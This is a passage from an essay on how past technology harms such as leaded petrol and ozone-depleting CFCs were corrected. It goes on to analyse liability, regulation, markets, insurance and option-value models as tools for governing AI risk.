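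The United States began phasing out leaded petrol partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which car makers planned to use to meet new pollution limits. The government required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974, and soon began to restrict lead for health reasons too. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent, closely following the fall in leaded fuel. This was some of the best evidence yet that petrol was a major source of the lead in people's blood, and it persuaded the government to cut the permitted amount much further in 1985. The United States banned leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles in 1996.

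Other countries took longer. In 2002, when UNEP began its campaign, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped in 2006, and Algeria, the last country, used up its supplies in July 2021. The lag from the first deaths was about 50 years in the United States and 97 years worldwide.

Leaded petrol is estimated to have done enormous damage. Kannampilly (2021), in *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, reports UNEP's estimate that ending its use will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths and save over $2.4 trillion a year. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben calculated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points. Both figures come from models and could be well off, but the harm would still be vast if they were several times too high.

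Henderson foresaw the trouble with leaded fuel in 1925, when only a small part of the world's fuel contained lead, though Collingridge may have been right that nobody could have foreseen it in 1908. Henderson lacked proof, and the government had left the main research to companies that did not want to find it.

### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930. Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* notes that people have called him a "one-man environmental disaster". CFCs seemed to make refrigerators safer because they replaced poisonous or flammable gases. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam.

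In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland hypothesized in *Nature* that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. CFCs hardly break down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom can destroy an ozone molecule without being used up, so one atom may destroy many thousands. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, and losing much of it would endanger people, crops and wildlife.

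The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss caused by CFCs. Canada and some Scandinavian countries took similar steps. Acting in anticipation was fairly cheap in this case because spray cans work with other gases. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and industrial solvents, and world CFC production began to rise again in the 1980s.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1970s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the processing software had flagged them as possible errors. The leading models had predicted a slow, mild loss over the whole world because they left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds over the poles, which make chlorine far more destructive.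 Scientists had correctly identified the dangerous chemical but had not expected the hole.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, just over two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. American research aircraft were still collecting the measurements over Antarctica that would tie the hole firmly to chlorine. The original treaty would only have halved production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, which was too little to stop chlorine from building up. But it required governments to reassess the controls regularly, and they soon tightened them. An amendment in London in 1990 provided for a full phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries. In Copenhagen in 1992, rich countries brought their deadline for CFCs forward to 1996. The Kigali amendment of 2016 dealt with substitutes that warm the climate but do not destroy ozone.

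The companies that made CFCs also helped. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It then resisted regulation for years, but in March 1988 it announced that it would stop production. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest expected to sell the substitutes.

Monitoring under the treaty has also revealed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon after the discovery.

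The ozone layer is recovering, but very slowly. Chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaked in the early 1990s, around 15 years after the ozone hole began to form, which is a reasonable estimate of the response lag. The chemicals already in the air will last much longer. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has an average atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years, so if all emissions stopped today, about 61 percent of it would still be there in 50 years. The 2022 international scientific assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

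The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the protocol and its amendments will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Most of those people had not been harmed when governments signed, and many had not been born, so the protocol was partly a case of anticipation. The 1974 hypothesis made that possible. When the hole appeared, scientists already had a suspected cause, and diplomats had been discussing controls for years. Without that earlier work, scientists might have spent much of the 1990s looking for the cause. The limits that biologists placed on recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, before the technique had hurt anyone, are one purer case of anticipation.

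### What made some harms easier to fix?

| | Steamboat boilers | Airliners | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | At once | At once | Rarely, outside factories | Only with instruments |
| **Traceable to a cause** | After experiments in the 1830s | Usually within months or a few years | Very difficult for decades | Yes, because a theory came first |
| **Frequent** | Several explosions in most years | Many crashes at first, few now | Continuous exposure | One gradual loss worldwide |
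| **Reversible** | Deaths are permanent, but safe boilers end the danger | Deaths are permanent, but repairs end the danger | Damage to children is mostly permanent | Ozone recovers over decades |
| **Entrenched** | Boats yes, unsafe boilers less so | Aircraft yes, individual faults less so | Yes, in engines and refineries | Yes, but substitutes were available |
| **Response lag** | 36 years | About 5 years for the Comet, 2 for the 737 MAX | About 50 years in the US, 97 worldwide | About 15 years |

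Visible harm gets attention, but not always a fast response. Boiler explosions were at least as dramatic as plane crashes, yet governments took several times longer to respond to them. The main difference seems to be that by the 1950s governments had permanent accident investigators and regulators who could ground an aircraft, while in the 1820s Congress had nobody who could explain why a boiler had burst.

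Frequent accidents make a technology easier to fix when they are separate and fairly small. Each plane crash gives investigators another chance to find a fault, and they can compare the crashed flight with flights that landed safely. Leaded petrol harmed far more people, but people learned much less from it because the harm was spread thinly over almost everyone. They couldn't learn to protect the ozone layer from repeated failures, because there is only one atmosphere.

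Entrenchment mattered less than Collingridge might lead us to expect. All four technologies were in wide use by the time people corrected them, but people could keep using them after replacing the boats' weak boilers, the aircraft's badly designed cabin, the additive in petrol and the gas in refrigerators. A technology can be entrenched while its harmful part is quite easy to remove. Correction would be much harder if the harm came from the same feature that made the product useful.

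A long delay before a fix does more damage when the harm is hard to reverse. When inspectors condemned a bad boiler, it stopped endangering anyone. But a child exposed to lead in 1970 gained almost nothing from the ban in 1996, and the ozone layer will stay thinner for decades after the world ended nearly all CFC production. If harm accumulates or lasts, a remedy has to start well before the damage becomes intolerable, and that usually requires some prediction.

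### The failures missing from the record

We cannot infer from these four cases how often reactive governance works, because they are famous partly for having eventually been remedied. By contrast, *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) describes how the British government did not introduce regular boiler inspections, even though boilers on land killed many people and led to official inquiries and repeated demands for action. Bartrip cites another historian's complaint that scholars have concentrated on reforms that succeeded and neglected those that failed.

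Using history to judge the very worst risks has a deeper problem. If a technology had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be left to list it as a case. This is a form of *survivorship bias*, the mistake of drawing conclusions from what has lasted while ignoring what has disappeared.

Suppose 1,000 civilisations each adopt ten technologies, and each technology has a 10 percent chance of destroying the civilisation that adopts it. On average, about 349 civilisations will survive all ten, since 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.349. Historians in those 349 will correctly write that their society has always fixed its technologies in time, which is also what historians would write in a world with no such risk.

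This makes a clean record weak evidence that the risk is low, though it does not show that the risk is high. Near misses are more informative because people survive to study them, and ozone depletion may have been one. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine does. He thought that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole over the whole world, in every season, by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

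## When are courts, regulators and markets enough?

Courts, regulators and markets all helped to correct problems with earlier technologies, but each sometimes failed. Each can make companies more careful only under certain conditions, most of which we can show with simple arithmetic.

### How the threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful

A company is *liable* for a harm if a court can make it pay the victims. The payment comes after the harm, but a company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent it. Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) illustrates this with an example, shown below in dollars. An accident would do $100,000 of harm to strangers, and the company can spend money on care to make an accident less likely.

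| Care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Average harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 15% | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Moderate | $3,000 | 10% | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| High | $6,000 | 8% | $8,000 | $14,000 |

Moderate care is best for society because it has the lowest total cost. High care would prevent a few more accidents, but the company would spend another $3,000 to avoid $2,000 of harm. If the company never has to pay for accidents, it will take no care, since care costs it money and only strangers benefit. If it always has to pay, its own costs are those in the last column, so it will choose moderate care.

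Lawyers call this second rule *strict liability*, because the company pays however careful it was. Under the more common rule of *negligence*, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. If the court expects moderate care, the company will again choose it, because moderate care costs $3,000 and taking no care would cost $15,000 on average.

Both rules work in the example, but negligence requires more of a court. Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that under strict liability, a court that knows who caused the harm only has to measure it. Under negligence, the court also has to work out how much care the company took and how much would have been best. That is hard when a technology is new and nobody has settled on good practice.

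Negligence also does little to limit how often a careful company takes a risk. Suppose the company earns $5,000 each time it does something that could cause the accident. It will go ahead because it has to pay only $3,000 for care, even though the activity costs society $13,000 in care and average harm. Under strict liability it would stop, because it would have to pay for the harm as well.

### Shavell's four considerations

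Lawsuits can make companies careful, and so can safety rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, says the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer could escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

A man who cuts down a tree in his garden knows much more than any government office about the danger to his neighbour's garage. It makes sense to leave the decision to him and make him pay if the tree damages the garage. But an agency can learn how to pasteurise milk as well as any dairy can, and may understand the causes of cancer better than a factory owner does. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives these examples and sets out the argument mathematically.

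People and companies that cause harm can escape a lawsuit when victims cannot trace the harm to its source, when it appears many years later, or when it is spread so thinly that no victim would gain enough from suing. The harm from leaded petrol had all three features. Regulation works better than lawsuits in these cases because an inspector can enforce a rule without finding a victim.

Courts are generally cheaper to run than regulators because they act only after something goes wrong. If every company took enough care to prevent all accidents, there would be no lawsuits to pay for, but a regulator would still have to employ inspectors.

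The remaining consideration, whether the injurer can pay, matters most for very large harms.

### The company that cannot pay

Suppose the company in the example would have only $30,000 left after paying for care. An accident still does $100,000 of harm, but the company can't lose more than it has. Under strict liability, its costs are now:

| Care | Cost of care | Average payment to victims | Company's total cost |
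|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Moderate | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| High | $6,000 | $2,400 | $8,400 |

The company does best by taking no care. Moderate care costs $3,000 and lowers the chance of an accident by five percentage points, so it is worthwhile for the company only if an accident would cost it at least $60,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is named after the legal term for someone who is too poor to pay what a court awards.

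The chance of escaping a lawsuit also weakens a company's incentive to take care, and it compounds the effect of limited assets. A company with $80,000 would take moderate care if its victims always sued, and so would a company that could pay in full but was sued only 70 percent of the time. But a company with $80,000 and a 70 percent chance of being sued expects an accident to cost it only $56,000, so it takes no care.

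In Shavell's general version, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *h* is the harm, *y* is the company's assets and *q* is the chance that victims sue. Society wants to minimise *x + p(x)h*, but the company minimises *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The two expressions are the same only if victims always sue and the company can always pay.

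Companies can't pay more in damages than they own, so liability gives them no additional reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. Even the largest companies couldn't pay for the worst harms. If courts valued each life at $10 million, a company that caused a pandemic killing ten million people would owe $100 trillion, far more than any company is worth.

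A negligence rule reduces this problem. The company with $30,000 can spend $3,000 on moderate care and owe nothing after an accident, which is cheaper than paying an average of $4,500 if it takes no care. It will be careful as long as it has more than $20,000, compared with $60,000 under strict liability. But negligence works only if the court knows what careful behaviour looks like. Strict liability is therefore better when courts do not understand a technology, but it gives companies that cannot pay for the harm less reason to be careful. An AI accident could easily involve both such a court and such a company.

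### Using rules and lawsuits together

Shavell shows why using both rules and lawsuits is often better than using only one. In his numerical example, an accident could do $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. Each company knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only how the figures are distributed, so it has to make every company spend the same minimum amount on care. Without lawsuits, the best minimum would be $86.12.

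| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better, if used alone | Best minimum spending if used together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Lawsuits | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Lawsuits | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Rules | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, combining lawsuits with a regulatory minimum is better than using either alone. The threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies spend more than the minimum, so the regulator can lower it and stop burdening the safer ones. In the last row, the threat is too weak to push any company beyond the minimum, so lawsuits add nothing to the rule.

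Shavell suggests that governments have roughly followed this logic. They leave most everyday accidents to the courts and regulate dangers such as explosives and industrial pollution.

Advanced AI has features of both groups. Its developers usually know more about their own systems than any government does, which favours lawsuits. But they might be unable to pay for the worst harms, which favours rules. According to Shavell, rules also become more valuable when the regulator knows that a danger is greater than companies believe. This may be true of some AI risks, since a government could know more about biological weapons than a software company does.

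### Can existing law handle AI?

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that existing law can mostly handle new technologies. He thinks legislatures usually overreact to them. He would rely instead on the *common law*, the general rules that judges have built up through past decisions, because these rules cover wrongs such as fraud and carelessness whatever tool someone uses to commit them.

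One of Dickinson's examples is false statements by chatbots, which nobody at the company wrote. Defamation law may still apply, because courts have long held companies responsible for careless errors that no person intended. One court held a telephone company in Georgia liable after its directory changed a car repair shop's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear". On the same principle, Dickinson argues, an AI company could be liable if a badly designed chatbot defames someone, or if the company learns of a false statement and leaves it in place.

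Dickinson accepts that some AI accidents will be harder to judge. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist and hits another car. The cause might be a programmer's decision, poor training data or an unforeseen interaction between parts of the system, and the victim may be unable to prove which.

The common law has some ways around this. If an accident normally happens only through carelessness, a court can presume that the defendant was careless. The classic case, from 1863, concerned a barrel that fell from a flour dealer's window onto a passer-by. When drivers sued Toyota over cars that suddenly accelerated, a court let the case go ahead even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the exact software fault. Courts could also apply strict liability. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed that an AI system should count as reasonable if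 it does less harm than the average for all the people and machines doing the same task. Applying this test does not require anyone to understand the software.

These methods could work well for accidents that happen often, hurt identifiable people and cost no more than the company can pay. But Dickinson is mainly concerned with how judges should assign responsibility, and assigning it better does not give a company more money to compensate victims. Elliott made a related objection in *Goal Analysis versus Institutional Analysis of Toxic Compensation Systems*, arguing that many of the problems with compensating people poisoned by chemicals would remain however courts adjusted their legal doctrines.

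Courts are also slow, as some of Dickinson's own material shows. He praises how judges applied ordinary negligence law to early elevators, but in an 1895 case he cites, Wisconsin's highest court rejected a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. New York's highest court abandoned that requirement in 1916, in a case about a defective car wheel, and some states took decades to follow. A single case can also take years. A lawsuit over a driver who died in 2018 while using Tesla's Autopilot ended in 2024 with a settlement, which sets no precedent for other courts.

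Judges and juries are rarely experts in the technology they have to judge. They see one dispute at a time, and much of their technical evidence comes from specialists the two sides have hired. One advantage of lawsuits is that a court can order a company to hand over internal documents that no regulator has asked for, but this usually happens after somebody has been hurt.

### Making companies pay for near misses

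The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way for lawsuits to discourage catastrophes that no company could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the harm.

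Suppose a company's AI system has a fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, or $100 million on average. The company would go bankrupt long before paying for the catastrophe, so it has too little reason to prevent it. The fault also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that does $10 million of harm. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the company would pay an extra $100 million on average. It would then have about the right incentive to fix the fault, provided it could afford the $1 billion.

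The calculation is easy with invented numbers, but a real court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they are 100 times as large.

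Large penalties for near misses could also discourage companies from reporting their mistakes the way American pilots do. An AI company facing a $1 billion penalty would have a strong reason to settle with the victims of a small accident and keep the details secret.

Weil's proposal also can prevent a catastrophe only if companies expect smaller, related accidents to happen first and expect courts to punish companies for them. The threat of punitive damages does little if a dangerous system is likely to cause a catastrophe without causing a smaller accident first.

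### What regulators need

A regulator can stop a company from doing something dangerous before anyone is hurt, even if the company could never pay for the harm. To do this well, the regulator needs information that companies often keep to themselves, legal authority to demand that information and act on it, and staff who can understand it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant, whom Dickinson cites, argues that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and money to regulate new technologies comprehensively. They therefore have to ask the industry's own experts for guidance.

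Regulators also need time. Between 1981 and 2010, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration took an average of more than seven years to issue a standard for protecting workers, according to *Workplace Safety and Health*, a 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The fastest standard took 15 months and the slowest took 19 years.

The slowest OSHA rule in the GAO's audit was a standard for scaffolds. A GAO official told Safety+Health, in *A delayed process*, that the auditors could not determine exactly what had happened because nobody had documented it. Weaver's *GAO to OSHA* reports that another rule, on a toxic form of chromium, took 12 years. The dangers of scaffolds and chromium change little over such a period. An average OSHA rule begun in early 2019 would be finished in about late 2026, and ChatGPT would have appeared roughly halfway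 through.

OSHA is unusually slow to adopt rules. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that its process takes about 50 percent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's. That would mean about five years for the EPA and four years or less for the Transportation Department, which includes the agency that regulates airbags.

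Experts and officials told GAO that OSHA was slow because of growing procedural requirements, changing priorities and the strict standard courts apply to challenged rules. Some of this delay has a purpose, since hearings and legal challenges can expose a bad rule before it does damage. More of them might have improved the steamboat law of 1838.

OSHA can also issue emergency standards, which take effect much sooner. *GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2012) reports that OSHA had not issued one since 1983 because it had struggled to assemble the evidence that the law required. It issued emergency standards again in 2021 because of COVID-19. One would have required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested, but the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022. An agency may therefore be unable to use emergency powers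 that the law appears to give it.

### Capture and outdated rules

Regulators can also end up serving the industry they are supposed to control, a problem known as *capture*. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A company with a lot at stake will spend heavily to influence a rule, while each member of the public loses only a little and has many other concerns.

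Dickinson gives elevator licensing as an early example. In 1901 Minnesota required elevator operators in cities of more than 50,000 people to hold a licence. The operators' union presumably welcomed the rule. He expects large technology companies to shape AI rules in a similar way. They can also comply more easily than small competitors can. When Mississippi required social media companies to check their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

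Capture can also make rules too weak, so it is not always a reason to have fewer of them. Companies still have influence if the government stays out, as they did when they funded research on leaded petrol.

Rules can go out of date as well. Early elevator laws specified details such as rope strength and brake type. If a law requires a particular device, engineers may have to keep using it after inventing a better one. And if changing a rule takes as much work as writing it did, an agency may keep the old one or issue informal guidance. Dickinson calls this *ossification* and considers it especially harmful for technologies that change quickly.

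Regulators can avoid part of the problem by specifying a result and leaving the method to engineers. For instance, they can limit the force on a dummy's head in a crash test without telling manufacturers how to build the airbag. This requires a reliable way to measure the result. Engineers can easily measure the force on a dummy, but researchers may need years to agree on how to measure an AI system's safety.

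### When buyers reward safety

Competition can make products safer without any court or regulator. Suppose the buyer is the person at risk in Shavell's example. A company that takes moderate care has to charge $3,000 more than one that takes none, but its product reduces the buyer's average loss by $5,000. An informed buyer gains $2,000 on average by choosing the safer product, so the careful company will win customers.

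Markets reward safety only if buyers can tell which product is safer. If they can't, they will probably choose the cheaper one, and the careful company will lose business. In 1854 the inventor Elisha Otis showed buyers that his elevator was safe by standing on a raised platform in New York and having an assistant cut the rope. His brake stopped the fall within inches. But buyers can also be wrong about a risk. Dickinson relates that three years later, a New York department store installed a passenger elevator and then removed it because customers refused to use it.

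Polinsky and Shavell argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that market forces and regulation may already do so much to make widely sold products safe that lawsuits are not worth their cost. Their argument is most convincing when the people hurt are customers who can easily learn about the danger.

Competition does much less to protect people other than the buyer. If an accident would hurt somebody else, the buyer who chooses the safer product pays $3,000 extra and gets nothing in return. A few kind buyers might pay it, but a company cannot count on them.

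In theory, the people at risk could pay the company to be careful, but there may be thousands of them, and arranging a deal would cost too much. They also cannot bargain over a danger they do not know about, and *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* notes that victims of pollution do not always know about their exposure, for example to carcinogens in their water.

AI can cause both kinds of harm. If a program writes faulty code, its users suffer and may switch to a competitor, so developers have a good reason to fix the problem. But if a program helps a criminal defraud strangers, the criminal has no reason to switch. He might pay more for a version with fewer safeguards, in which case competition would make the product more dangerous.

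### What insurance can add

Insurance can make up for a company's inability to pay, but the companies that most need it have little reason to buy it. If Shavell's company with $30,000 insures itself for $100,000, 70% of its premium covers harm that it would never have paid for. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as Weil has proposed for AI developers.

Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer can check how careful they are. In the original example, a fair premium would be $15,000 for a company that takes no care and $10,000 for one that takes moderate care. The company would spend $3,000 on care to save $5,000 on its premium. But if the insurer has to charge the same premium either way, the company saves nothing by being careful, and insurance could make accidents more likely.

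Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, and a new technology has few. They also rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time. A fault in one widely used AI system could cause thousands of claims at once, and a big enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurers too.

### Which conditions depend on time?

Some of these conditions don't depend on how fast a technology changes. The market doesn't protect third parties, whether a product takes one year or fifty to spread. Other conditions require someone to learn, decide or act in time to make a difference, so they become harder to meet as change speeds up.

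| Institution | Condition for controlling harm | Does it depend on time? |
|---|---|---|
| **Courts** | Victims can trace the harm to whoever caused it | Yes, because finding a cause takes research |
| | Victims have enough reason to sue | Mostly no |
| | The injurer can pay for all the harm | Partly, because harm may outgrow the injurer's assets before a court acts |
| | Under negligence, the court can tell what careful behaviour is | Yes, because good practice takes time to develop |
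| | Rulings come while they still apply to the products in use | Yes |
| **Regulators** | The agency understands the risk | Yes, because its knowledge can go out of date |
| | It has legal authority to act | Only if the legislature still has to grant it |
| | It has enough skilled staff | Yes, because hiring and training take time |
| | It can resist pressure from industry | Mostly no |
| | It can write and revise rules before the technology changes | Yes |
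| **Markets** | Buyers can tell which product is safer | Yes, because they need experience or tests |
| | Buyers bear the harm themselves | No |
| | Buyers can switch to a safer product | Partly, because switching gets harder as people come to depend on a product |
| **Insurers** | They can check how careful a company is | Partly, because they have to learn what to check |
| | They have enough past claims to set a premium | Yes |
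| | They could pay for the worst case | No |

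## When does it pay to wait for evidence?

Courts, regulators and buyers need time to learn what a new technology does. A society can give them more time by delaying the technology, but this also delays the benefits. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how bad the harm could be, whether people could undo it, and whether they can learn about it without using the technology.

### The value of keeping a choice open

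The economist Claude Henry used the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. If the planners keep the forests, they can still build the road later if they need it, but if they cut the forests down, they will not live to see them grow back. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind taking risks.

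Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a similar result in the same year. *Option value* is the extra value of waiting when people will know more before they have to decide. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) points out that postponing a decision gains nothing if nobody learns anything in the meantime. He also admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had simply used the average.

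### A technology that may be harmful

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. By the end of the first period, everyone will know whether it is harmful, even if nobody has used it. The harm might be 30, in which case people can stop it after one period, or it might be 200 and impossible to undo.

| | If safe (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Average |
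|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, harm of 30 | 20 | −20 | 16 |
| Deploy now, harm of 200 | 20 | −190 | −1 |
| Wait until the truth is known | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Deploying now and stopping if something goes wrong is better with the smaller harm, but waiting is better with the larger one. Compared with waiting, deploying now gains the first period's benefit of 10 but adds an average harm equal to the chance of harm multiplied by its size. When the chance is 10 percent, waiting is therefore better if the harm would be more than 100.

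Option value is easiest to overlook when the harm is a little above that level. If the harm were 150, deploying now would yield 4 on average. An analyst who compared deploying now only with never using the technology would approve deployment, although waiting would yield 9.

The option value is how much more waiting is worth if people will know the truth by the second period. With that knowledge, waiting is worth 9. Without it, a harm of 200 would average 20 against a benefit of 10, so people would not use the technology and would gain nothing. The option value is therefore 9. With a harm of 30, they would use the technology in the second period even without knowing the truth and gain 7 on average, so the option value is only 2.

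Deploying now can be better than waiting even when the harm is irreversible. Suppose the harm of 30 continued into the second period even after people stopped using the technology. Deploying now would still yield 13, more than waiting would. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote a warning from the original 1974 article that an irreversible action can still be the right one.

### When only use reveals the harm

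In the cases so far, people learn the truth whether or not they go ahead. Fisher and Hanemann call this *independent learning*, and contrast it with *dependent learning*, in which people find out only by going ahead. An oil company can't be sure how much oil lies off the coast of California until it drills some wells. But biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental decisions were more like the forest example.

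Even then, waiting helps only if somebody does the research. People might have learned little from delaying leaded petrol, for example, because the companies that sold it did most of the research.

If people in the example can learn about the technology only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting. They face the same 10 percent chance of losing 200 in the second period, so they never use it, and the value of waiting falls from 9 to 0.

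A small trial can recover most of that value. If people use the technology at 1 percent of full scale in the first period, they gain 0.1, and if it is harmful they lose 2 instead of 200. If the trial shows whether the technology is safe, they can then use a safe one fully in the second period. The total is 10.1 if the technology is safe and −1.9 if it is harmful, or 8.9 on average, which is almost as good as learning whether it is safe without using it first.

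But the trial has to be good at finding the harm, because if it might miss a real danger, a clean result can't assure people that the technology is safe. In this example, the trial would have to expose a harmful technology a little over half the time before a clean result could justify full use. Small trials are poor at detecting rare harms. For example, a trial of the 1976 swine flu vaccine on a few thousand people would probably have missed the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

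The harm must also be smaller when fewer people use the technology. A trial of a new battery in 100 homes endangers about 100 homes, but a trial of a contagious virus in one town can endanger the whole world. If a single careless user could cause the whole loss of 200, the trial would yield −10.9 on average. That is much worse than full deployment, because the trial would carry the same risk for a hundredth of the first period's benefit.

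### Why two models of AI adoption disagree

Economists have built models of AI adoption that lead to nearly opposite advice, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of ChatGPT even if it turned out to harm learning.

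They assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many industries use the technology. In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so each year without one lowers the estimated chance, to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40.

An industry should adopt a new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the industries using it could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. They also assume that the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. Under these assumptions, the least dangerous industries should adopt first, and full adoption should take about 40 years.

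If the new technology instead improves faster, by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Their formula implies that the first industry should switch after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous industries should wait longer. One reason is that they assume a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the damage grows faster too. The other is that when people expect very large benefits far into the future, they lose relatively little from a short delay.

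The result holds only if the damage in an industry exceeds the technology's output there. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. The starting figure of 20 percent is only an illustration. Acemoglu and Lensman got it by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for less extreme kinds of misuse.

Two other assumptions matter for the question of AI's speed. The first is that the new technology improves more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future (4 percent a year in the example), so the model cannot describe explosive growth. The second is that everyone recognises the disaster as soon as it happens, and every industry that can switch back does so at once. If the response lagged, harm could grow before anyone stopped it, which would strengthen the case for caution.

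Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a different tax for each industry. If that is too complicated, it could let the safer industries adopt freely and keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that people learn simply by waiting. In the main version of his model, the chance of discovering a real harm during the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, from zero if nobody uses it to certainty if everyone does.

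The earlier example shows why this can favour speed. Suppose the harm is 30 and people can stop it, but the chance that the technology is harmful is now 40 percent. Using it for one period loses 2 on average. But there is a 60 percent chance that people will find it safe and gain 10 in the second period, which adds 6 on average. Full use therefore yields 4 on average, while waiting yields nothing. If researchers could learn in a laboratory, at no cost, whether the technology is harmful, waiting would yield 6 on average and be the better choice.

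Gans compares the best rate of adoption in the first period with the best rate if people could not learn. An optimist here thinks the benefit of AI exceeds the average harm, and a pessimist thinks the opposite.

| | If people can stop using AI | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| **They learn through use** | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| **They learn in the laboratory** | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists make no change |

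The bottom right cell is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's model. A pessimist who can learn only through use may adopt some AI even if the decision is irreversible, because a good result could justify using much more later.

Gans's assumption about learning is also extreme. In his model, if 1 percent of the economy tried AI, there would be only a 1 percent chance of detecting a real harm. In the example with a 10 percent chance of harm, a trial that found none would lower that chance only to 9.9 percent, so the trial would be almost useless. Yet in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for general readers, Gans recommends small experiments to find harms while the damage can still be limited. The advice is sensible, but it works only if small experiments reveal far more than they do in his model.

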